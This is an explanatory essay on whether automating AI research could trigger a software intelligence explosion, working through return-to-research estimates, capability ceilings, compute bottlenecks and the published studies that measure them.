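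### What early measurements can settle

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is super-exponential but finite at every date. In the economists' equation, by contrast, rising growth rates imply a hyperbola and therefore a singularity.

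Whether the integral of 1/f(A) is finite depends on f at every level up to infinity, but a measurement covers only a short stretch. Returns that are weak now could later become strong enough to produce a singularity, and strong returns could fade. Local measurements therefore cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without a strong assumption about the shape of f. Ord treats an elasticity of dA/dt to A above 1 (λ > β in Jones's equation) as some evidence for an explosion, and an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows.

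Even within the simple model, it is hard to measure which side of the borderline a research programme is on. For example, two programmes might both take twelve months to double their efficiency for the first time, one with λ at 0.55 and β at 0.5, and the other with the values exchanged. Progress accelerates in the first, where r is 1.1, and slows in the second, where r is about 0.9. The third doubling, completed more than two years in, takes 11.2 months in the first programme and 12.9 in the second. Existing measures of AI progress are too rough to detect this difference reliably, although in the model the first programme's efficiency reaches infinity in finite time while the second's growth rate falls towards zero.

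This seriously limits claims about the distant end of the curve. It matters less for the questions companies and governments face, because what happens over the next five or ten doublings depends mostly on returns over those doublings, and a measured r well above or below 1 is evidence about those returns.

### Ceilings

An explosion also requires room for improvement, which the simple model treats as unlimited. Ord lists several limits that might stop a real process. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts, and would face systems too chaotic to predict. Progress might stop sooner, because the best silicon chips may fall well below what physics allows, and the best neural networks well below the best possible algorithms. Training data may also lack information that people never write down.

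Discussions of an explosion often assume that it would continue to the limits of intelligence. If it stopped at a lower ceiling, the resulting AI would be far from omniscient. That ceiling might depend on the kind of system a company started with, so rival companies' AIs might end up at different levels.

Estimates of the ceiling on software are largely guesswork. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, needed a figure for a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with uncertain quantities drawn at random from chosen ranges. For the part of the ceiling beyond the efficiency of the human brain, they asked various people how software could improve further and how large they guessed each gain would be, then had others review the results. One reviewer objected that there could be further fundamental improvements, and Davidson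 and Houlden allowed for these to avoid biasing the estimate downwards.

The paper calls these limits especially speculative. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors went further and accepted that the true uncertainty is far greater than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. It would also put more probability on low ceilings, making both short-lived and enormous bursts more likely.

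The height of the ceiling affects the size of an explosion much more than its length. In the accelerating example with a first doubling of twelve months, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 62 months, a millionfold in 73 and a billionfold in 75. If nothing slowed growth before the ceiling, raising it from a thousandfold to a billionfold would prolong the explosion by only thirteen months. The interviews that Davidson and Houlden relied on are therefore mainly evidence about how large an explosion would be. Its timing depends on λ, β and the length of the first doubling.

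When r is below 1, the ceiling matters less because growth slows with or without one. If r is 0.75, the company with the tenfold jump needs about ten years to improve efficiency a millionfold, and by then each doubling takes more than a year and a half.

A ceiling may also give little warning. The standard equation for growth that levels off, the logistic curve, subtracts a small term that grows as the quantity approaches its limit K:

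dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

At one-eighth of the limit, growth is still at seven-eighths of its original rate, though only three doublings remain. If software followed this pattern, researchers would see roughly exponential growth until just before the limit. If difficulty instead rose gradually over many doublings, r would fall below 1 well before the limit, and the slowdown would be visible for years. Ord points out that such a slowdown might come from the systems' growing size and complexity rather than from nearing the limit, in which case progress could stop far below the best possible software.

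### Ten years in one

Progress can become dangerously fast without a continually rising growth rate, a shrinking generation time or a singularity. Ord ends with the case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stays constant. If human researchers alone would have followed the path A(t), the path becomes A(10t). A steady exponential remains a steady exponential, with a growth rate ten times as high.

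The size of such a speed-up is also the same on every scale of capability, because it compares dates. Whether one counts chess ratings or odds, the system that people would have built in 2040 without AI's help arrives on the same earlier date. Solomonoff tried to convey what a scientific community a hundred times as large might mean by imagining that the inventions of the previous hundred years, from relativity and the car to nuclear weapons and the digital computer, had all arrived in a single year. At Ord's constant tenfold speed-up, each calendar year would bring the progress that people alone would have made in a decade, and society would have one year to adapt to it.

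## How quickly AI research gets harder

On fixed compute, AI research accelerates by itself only if the return to research, r, is above 1. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency grows by 30 per cent a year while effort grows by 15 per cent, r is 2. This method follows from Jones's equation when both rates are steady, and it avoids measuring λ and β separately. It gives about 0.14 for corn yields and about 5 for computer chips, so the estimate depends heavily on which growth rates are used.

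### Chips and the whole economy

Critics of the intelligence explosion often rely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a study of research across American industries. Its main example, and that of the 2020 version in the *American Economic Review*, is the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research.

Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the percentage improvement in a technology per researcher. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that rising salaries wouldn't be counted as more researchers. They found that research productivity had fallen in almost every case they examined, including most crops, medicine and more than 85 per cent of the firms in their sample, whereas many growth models assume that it is constant.

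That result rejects a β of zero but does not establish whether β is greater than λ. On that question, the same paper's estimates for chips and for the economy give opposite answers. The last row below uses Bloom and colleagues' assumption that λ is 1.

| | Chips, 1971–2014 | US economy, 1930–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement per year | 35% | about 1.5% |
| Fall in research productivity per year | 6.8% | 5.3% |
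| β | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| r | about 5 | about 0.3 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet β is far lower for chips. β measures how much harder research gets for each one per cent of improvement, and chips improved more than twenty times as fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in chip research fell so steeply because the research expanded so fast. Better chips are useful almost everywhere, so it was worth paying for more and more researchers.

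Counting doublings gives the same r for chips. Density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times.

The figure for the economy is less stable. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the published article's central estimate of β as 3.1, which raises r only from 0.29 to 0.32. The estimates for crops vary more. Bloom and colleagues calculated β in two ways for each crop and got between 3.7 and 7.2 for corn, soybeans and wheat. For cotton, one calculation gave 2.5 and the other gave a negative number, meaning that cotton research had become more productive.

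An r of 0.3 would prevent acceleration in a loop where ideas feed back only into research labour, but not necessarily in the economy-wide loop that Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled, where extra output also pays for more machines. If β were 3.4 and machines did all the research, the model's condition for acceleration would hold once machines did about 71 per cent of the work in goods production, provided machines were good substitutes for people.

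The value of r also depends on the measure of progress. If we measured chip progress by the square of density, each doubling of density would count as two doublings, and r would be about 10 instead of 5. Doubling algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles AI labour, but doubling crop yields has no similar effect on research labour, so low values of r for farming are weak evidence about AI software.

### Whose research counts

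Bloom and colleagues tested their chip result by counting research spending in different ways. The table adds the r that each count implies, with density doubling 21.5 times in every case.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Only the semiconductor share of each firm's research | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates | 11-fold | 6.2 |
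| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Broader count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |

Intel's data give the lowest estimated return because its research spending grew much faster than the industry's, from only 0.4 per cent of the industry total in 1971. Erdil and colleagues warn that the same problem affects new fields in general. A narrow count of researchers starts from a low base and grows quickly, which lowers the estimate of r, while a broad count grows slowly and raises it.

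For chips, the choice of whom to count toward research effort changes the size of r but not the conclusion that r is above 1. Effort would have had to rise about three-million-fold, as density did, to bring r down to 1. Software estimates of r are much closer to 1, so the same choice can put them above or below it.

The assumed value of λ matters less. When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with λ at 0.75, the annual fall in chip research productivity shrank from 6.8 to 5.1 per cent, and β fell to about 0.15. The ratio of λ to β, r, was still about 5.

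### When the shortcut fails

Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort can mislead when a field is not growing steadily. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same staff for ten years. Its technology will still improve, though more and more slowly if β is above 0. Because research effort hasn't grown, the division gives an infinite r, however quickly new ideas are getting harder to find.

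Jones's equation shows which way the error goes. Each year the growth rate of A itself changes by approximately:

(λ × growth rate of effort) − (β × growth rate of A)

If the result is zero, growth is steady and the shortcut gives the correct r. If progress is slowing, the second term is larger, and the shortcut overstates r. If progress is speeding up, the shortcut understates it.

Erdil and colleagues found a large error of this kind in computer chess, using data from 2013 to 2024 on Stockfish, an open-source program. They treated a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of software efficiency, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4. They then fitted Jones's equation to the whole series, allowing for random variation and sudden jumps,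 such as when Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. This gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83.

With those values, the formula above implies that Stockfish's growth rate was falling by about 17 per cent a year. Some of the progress attributed to growth in testing under the shortcut came from a stock of easy improvements.

Even the better estimate of r, 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, leaves open whether r is below 1 or slightly above it. If r is 0.83 and every gain in efficiency produced a proportional gain in testing, each doubling would take only about 6 per cent longer than the last.

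The data are also imperfect evidence about cause and effect. Erdil and colleagues point out that developers may put more effort into a field that looks promising, in which case expected progress would drive effort as well as effort driving progress. Their measure of effort also counts test runs, which use computing power, rather than the people who thought of the changes, so it may be a poor guide to what more researchers would achieve with the same computers.

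The figures for the American economy have a different weakness. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data that Bloom and colleagues had used and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But productivity and research effort had risen together so closely since 1948, with a correlation of 0.974, that their effects were very hard to separate. The 67 years of data gave about as much information about λ and β individually as three independent observations would have.

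They could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. In their view, anyone who believes that more researchers caused the growth needs other evidence. This weakens the critics' best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. It doesn't help proponents much either, because if extra human researchers made no difference, there would be less reason to expect that extra AI researchers would.

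### Estimates for software

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for the rate of progress over a period of years. These were image recognition, *reinforcement learning* (training a system by trial and error), programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan within a set of numerical limits. To measure effort, they counted the people who wrote research papers in each field.

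One observation can't determine both λ and β, so they used Bayesian statistics, which start with a range of plausible values and narrow it using the data. They deliberately kept the starting assumptions vague, with the middle 90 per cent of values for r running from about 0.03 to 37.5, centred on 1. The table gives the results, including a rough range for Stockfish calculated from its standard error.

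| Software | Period | r, central estimate | r, 90% range | r, by dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, practice needed | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Stockfish chess program | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |

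Four of the five ranges include 1, and the fifth, for logic solvers, lies entirely above it. For image recognition and reinforcement learning, more than three-quarters of the probability is above 1, while for linear programming it is split about evenly above and below 1. Taken at face value, this is modest evidence that returns to software research have been high enough for acceleration.

However, these ranges assume that Jones's equation is right and that counting authors is a good way to measure effort, and one observation per field is too little to test either assumption. They also assume that β is positive, so we can't use them to tell whether research in these four fields got harder at all.

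The range for logic solvers, which looks the most favourable to proponents, relies on an especially rough measure of progress. A study of the field had concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and assumed that the solvers had also doubled in efficiency every two years.

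For image recognition, the growth in research effort is uncertain. Efficiency doubled about every 9 months, so an r of 1.45 implies that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months. Erdil and colleagues counted people who published on both computer vision and *deep learning*, the use of neural networks with many layers. This group was new and growing fast. If the effort that mattered had grown half as fast, because much of it came from researchers already working on images, r would be about 2.9. If it had grown twice as fast, perhaps because each researcher also had more computing power, r would be about 0.7.

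### Eth and Davidson's adjustments

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from the Epoch estimates and tries to work out r for AI software as a whole. Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, which has a central estimate of about 1.4. They also report that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch suggested r is at least as high for large language models, the systems most likely to do AI research.

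As a check, they look at algorithms in general. In problems with large datasets, the typical class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of American programmers rose about 12-fold and the number of computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, which they treat as growth of about 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They advise taking this estimate with "an especially large grain of salt". It relies on counts of programmers, most of whom don't invent algorithms.

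Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate for two reasons. Measures of training efficiency leave out improvements that multiply with it, such as better fine-tuning, better scaffolds and methods that make a model run faster. They think these could raise r by up to a factor of two. Some research also gives AI systems new abilities, which efficiency measures don't fully count, and they think this could plausibly double r again. Their best guess is that r was between 1 and 4 in the recent past.

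The upward adjustments to r are reasonable in principle. If the same researchers double training efficiency and also double the gain from scaffolds, their output has doubled twice. But some of these gains came from additional people. If the number of researchers working on fine-tuning and scaffolds grew faster than the number working on training, total effort grew faster too, and r would rise by less than the extra progress suggests.

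Eth and Davidson then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed compute. They say r would be nearer the bottom if progress needs large experiments, and nearer the top if methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and scaffolds, can contribute a lot. With λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long as the last at the bottom of the range and about 29 per cent less time at the top.

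The range of 0.5 to 2 is made up of informed guesses and is centred on the dividing line of 1, which is double the low end and half the high end. The only number in the chain measured for AI itself is the 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson multiply it by as much as four and then halve the result, based on judgement. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if people don't prevent it. That is a fair reading of their range, but it depends heavily on those judgements.

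Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software nears its limits, so a value measured between 2012 and 2022 may be too high for when AI systems take over the research, though less so if that happens soon.

### How fast algorithms have improved

Every estimate of r depends on a rate of algorithmic progress, and published rates differ widely. The table lists several that Eth and Davidson collected, along with the GPT-2 comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, all converted into yearly gains.

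| Measure of progress | Period | Doubling time | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train an image-recognition system (OpenAI) | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Efficiency of image recognition (Epoch) | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
| Compute to train a language model (Epoch) | 2012–2023 | 8 months (range 5–14) | 2.8-fold (range 1.8–5.3) |
| Training needed to match GPT-2's text prediction | 2019–2026 | 9 months | 2.5-fold |
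| Cost of running a language model of a given quality | from late 2021 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The fastest rate overstates software progress because it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The training measures probably understate it because they cover basic models, before developers add improvements such as fine-tuning. Eth and Davidson report that one such improvement often improves performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute would. They settle on a doubling time of about six months, between the 8-month and 3.6-month figures for language models.

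If the growth of effort is held fixed, r is proportional to the rate of progress, so the range of 5 to 14 months for language models changes r by a factor of almost three, even without any uncertainty about the number of researchers. In image recognition, the choice between the two measurements is enough to reverse the conclusion. Epoch's doubling time of 9 months gives an r of 1.45, while OpenAI's doubling time of 16 months would give about 0.8 if the number of authors still doubled every 13 months.

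For language models, the hard part is measuring the denominator, growth in research effort. The 700-fold gain since 2019 is about nine and a half doublings, so the shortcut gives an r above 1 only if research effort grew less than 700-fold in the same period, and whether it did depends on what counts as effort.

For example, suppose the number of researchers working on language models grew tenfold between 2019 and 2026. Counting only people, r would be about 2.8. But researchers also had far more computing power. Eth and Davidson list an Epoch estimate that training compute for leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, compute would have doubled about 15 times in seven years. Counting only compute, r would be about 0.6. If people and compute mattered equally, r would be almost exactly 1.

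Those figures are an illustration. The growth in staff is invented, and training compute may not have grown at the same rate as the compute researchers used for experiments. But the figures show why the historical record leaves r so uncertain. The test that r must exceed 1 also assumes that everything counted as effort grows along with algorithmic efficiency, which is easier to defend for AI researchers than for the chips they use.

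AI companies have better data than the public does. Cunningham and colleagues say that two of the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing in the companies' laboratories and how the companies divide research spending between people, data and compute. Public estimates have to rely on papers, authors and released models instead, although much of the leading work no longer appears in papers.

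### Gains that depended on more compute

People and compute grew at the same time, as inputs did in the American economy, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. There is also reason to think that some of the measured progress in algorithms resulted from growing compute.

Erdil and colleagues point out that a new method may save more compute on a large problem than on a small one, so algorithmic efficiency is not always a single number. For example, a new neural network design might halve the compute needed for a small model but cut it by nine-tenths for a model a thousand times as large. Researchers would report a twofold gain from the same design if they measured it on small models and a tenfold gain if they measured it on large ones.

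When companies train larger models every year, each measurement of progress partly reflects the increase in scale. Old methods also look worse at scales they weren't designed for. Gains of this kind would end if compute stopped growing.

Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and they count this as evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. They also cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025) on the possibility that a shortage of training compute will hold back AI capabilities. Eth and Davidson regard how strongly algorithmic progress depends on compute as an open question. They suggest investigating whether major advances such as the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models, were possible only because hardware was improving rapidly.

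The answer could determine whether r is above or below 1. If growing compute accounted for a quarter of the measured doublings in image recognition, the central estimate of r on fixed compute would fall from 1.44 to about 1.1. If it accounted for half, r would be about 0.7. The central estimate for logic solvers, 3.5, would remain above 1 in either case, but of the fields in the table, logic solving has the least in common with training a language model.

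## Whether compute and other inputs hold research back

If AI systems took over AI research, companies could multiply their research labour within months, but the stock of chips for testing new ideas would grow much more slowly. The test r > 1 does not account for this gap, because it treats research effort as a single quantity that rises with algorithmic efficiency. Chollet argued informally that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Economists judge how tight such a bottleneck is using the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another.

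### Combining labour and compute

The standard formula for combining two inputs is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Applied to research, it is:

F = [a · E^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is total research effort, E is experimental compute and L is research labour, each set to 1 at its present level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the percentage by which research effort would rise today if compute rose by one per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the mix of compute and labour responds to their relative price. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher.

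Suppose σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weights. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

F = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/L)

Ten times the labour on the same compute gives 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times the research. A hundred times the labour gives 1.98 times. As the number of AI researchers grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and research approaches twice its original pace.

This kind of ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^a · L^(1−a), which has no ceiling, although each extra researcher adds less than the one before. The table shows how many times faster research becomes with compute fixed, again with equal weights.

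| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 25,000 | No ceiling |

A σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 give similar results with ten times the labour, so experience with modest changes in staffing is weak evidence about the right-hand columns. The ceiling also depends on the weights. Raising compute's weight from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 2 to 1.5 when σ is 0.5, and from 32 to about 7.6 when σ is 0.83.

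### From a ceiling to a slowdown

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function into Jones's equation in place of labour. They hold compute fixed and assume that AI systems can do everything human researchers do, so labour rises with algorithmic efficiency. In the notation used here, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

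| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − a) · λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The first condition is the familiar r > 1. The second is stricter because only labour grows, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. In the third case, extra labour eventually adds nothing, so growth can keep accelerating only if discoveries get easier as efficiency rises. If they did, even a fixed human staff would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

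These conditions describe the long run, and growth can accelerate for a while before the ceiling matters. It accelerates whenever λ, multiplied by the percentage gain in research from one per cent more labour, exceeds β. With equal weights, that gain starts at half a per cent and, when σ is below 1, shrinks as labour grows. If r is 3, which is higher than most estimates for software, acceleration lasts until the gain falls to a third of a per cent. That happens once labour has doubled if σ is 0.5, or grown 32-fold if σ is 0.83. If r is 1.5, acceleration requires a gain above two-thirds of a per cent, so growth slows from the start when compute is fixed.

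### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when researchers became far more expensive relative to compute. σ is above 1 if the companies responded by raising compute per employee by a larger percentage than relative wages rose, and below 1 if they raised it by a smaller percentage.

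The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who aren't researchers. Wages come from financial statements where those exist, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental rate for the chips each company was probably using. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for experimental compute, so they estimated it using a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year.

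They then fitted two versions of the model. The first uses raw compute as the input alongside labour and estimates σ at 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for compute. The second replaces raw compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments*, meaning experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for how well it can extrapolate from smaller tests. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

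The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much compute per researcher. σ is 2 when the input is measured as raw compute. But if the company's largest training run has meanwhile grown a thousandfold, a near-frontier experiment now costs a hundred times as much relative to wages, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. The same purchases then give a σ of 0.5 when the input is measured as experiments.

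Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and methods:

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That description fits the last row less well, because its raw-compute estimate of σ is below 1. The standard error is about 0.1, so the estimate is compatible with a σ of 1 but does not support easy substitution.

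A more basic problem with the near-frontier estimates is that research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate of σ therefore reflects only whether staff numbers moved with relative prices for a given amount of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this version "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much. Cunningham and colleagues cite a far higher share for experiments at OpenAI in 2024, so even that year's ratio is uncertain.

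The raw-compute version has better data but fails Whitfill and Wu's own test. If it described research correctly, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate of σ, but doing so changes it completely. Both figures are hard to defend as measurements of σ, though the exercise does show that the two sides disagree about whether researchers need experiments at the scale of the latest models.

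### Davidson's case for a looser limit

A few months earlier, Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) had addressed the same question. It responded to Epoch AI, which had taken an estimate of σ from American manufacturing, 0.7, and argued that a value this low would make a software-driven explosion fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson calculated that a σ of 0.7 would limit research to about six times its present pace. The economic estimates he had heard of implied limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

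Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI. Most come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. This is a small sample of opinions, but it concerns worker quality, which data on factory staffing leave out.

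Davidson also thinks the ceilings are implausibly low. Unlimited researchers of unlimited ability could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and optimise every layer of the software. He finds it implausible that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than thirtyfold. A washing-machine factory has no comparable options, so this is a reasonable objection to borrowing numbers from manufacturing. But it replaces those numbers with judgement, and Davidson notes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

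Economists usually find a higher σ over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. As an extreme illustration, he imagines AI systems doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running the experiment. But AI systems need chips to think, and simulating a network this way would take far more computation than running it. The illustration therefore shows that labour could in principle replace experimental compute, but it doesn't show a way around a limit on total compute.

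His strongest argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to the CES function double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration then returns to λ > β. In an earlier Forethought report, Eth and Davidson made a similar point about the length of training runs and experiments.

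A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter. More efficient algorithms don't make more of these possible, because companies use the efficiency to train more capable models, and the experiments then have to be run near that new frontier. Davidson answers that this "proves too much". Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This answer is persuasive against a σ near zero, but growth in scale also opened up easy discoveries, since some algorithms show their advantage only on large models. Those discoveries could have hidden a slowdown caused by running fewer experiments.

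Davidson concludes that σ probably lies between 0.83 and 1. He argues that within this range the exact value matters little until AI labour is many thousands of times the human contribution. The table above supports him at ten times the labour, but at a thousand times the two ends of his range already differ by a factor of three. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year on existing hardware, and puts the chance of one despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent. He calls these probabilities very tentative.

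### Experiments that could settle it

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that existing data can do little more to settle the debate. They use OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 as an example. On their figures, compute spending rose about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the training efficiency of language models about threefold. They assume that each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity, which is true when companies minimise costs in competitive markets. They guess that compute's share is about two-thirds.

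Weighting the growth of the two inputs accordingly gives an r of about 0.95, assuming compute and labour both keep growing. If compute stays fixed and σ is 1, only labour's one-third weight counts, and r falls to about 0.3. On the same assumptions, research in any field would accelerate on fixed compute only if its r were above 3. Of the software fields that Erdil and colleagues examined, only logic solvers have a central estimate that high. Eth and Davidson had allowed for fixed compute by halving their range of 1 to 4. Dividing it by three instead gives 0.33 to 1.33, which is mostly below the threshold of 1.

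This reduction is too large if better algorithms also let experiments use less compute, and too small if σ is well below 1. To find out which, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Random assignment would avoid a problem with the company data, which is that firms may buy more compute because their research is going well.

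A trial that varies only compute would measure how much research depends on compute at current staffing levels. To estimate σ, the experimenters would also have to vary labour, for example by giving some groups many more AI agents. If the extra agents largely made up for a small compute budget, σ would be high.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could rely on small experiments, which would greatly weaken the argument that research is held back by the compute needed for near-frontier experiments. But a convincing test needs at least one run at the largest scale, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to resolve the whole question, since the model used to interpret them might be wrong.

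Jones's equation may handle sudden changes incorrectly. It allows an enormous research workforce to make enormous progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the existing level of software limits how much a burst of research can add. Ho and Whitfill think this version handles sudden changes better but is harder to estimate.

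### Data and human judgement

Cunningham and colleagues list compute, human labour and data as inputs that might run short. They distinguish a shortage of compute for experiments from shortages of compute for running AI researchers or for training the next model.

Data could hold research back because AI progress has relied on exponential growth in the amount available for training. A newsletter article from Forethought argues in reply that forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate only software progress, which means achieving the same capability with less compute and less data. This fits research cited by Cunningham and colleagues, which found that most algorithmic progress gets more out of the same data. Ho and Whitfill think much of what counts as software progress may really come from better data, in which case they would consider an explosion less likely. They propose experiments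 to separate software progress from improvements in data.

Human judgement differs from other limits because automation can reduce the need for it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, some of which only people can do. In the model, the share of human-only tasks shrinks as AI technology improves. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, AI does unlimited amounts of everything it can do, and a fixed human staff does the rest. Research can then run at most four times as fast as it did with people alone if half the tasks need people, and at most a hundred times as fast if a tenth do. Amdahl's law gives a limit of only ten times in the second case, because it assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can't compensate at all for a shortage of human work.

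Acceleration can continue if the ceiling rises quickly enough. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling quadruples each time the share of tasks only humans can do halves, so the outcome depends on how much progress each halving takes. However, the model deliberately excludes compute bottlenecks, and AI systems do not gain more chips by learning tasks that once needed a person.

### Chips and money as part of the loop

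More chips could come from the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes research in the others more productive. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. In a second loop, higher economic output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

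Automating a small share of research outside software can make growth accelerate, as in a simplified case with two sectors, software and chip design. Suppose each sector follows Jones's equation, and the AI labour that a fixed budget buys rises in proportion to both software efficiency and chip efficiency. If AI does a share b of a sector's research, that sector contributes b × r to the loop, and growth accelerates if the contributions add up to more than 1. With software fully automated and an r of 0.8, software contributes 0.8, which isn't enough by itself. Chip research has had an r of about 5, so automating 5 per cent of it adds 0.25, which brings the total to 1.05 and makes growth accelerate.

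The economic loop multiplies that total. If each 1 per cent gain in the AI labour a budget buys eventually raises the budget by 0.1 per cent, a total of 0.95 becomes about 1.05. Neither loop needs to be strong to push the system past the threshold when the others have brought it close.

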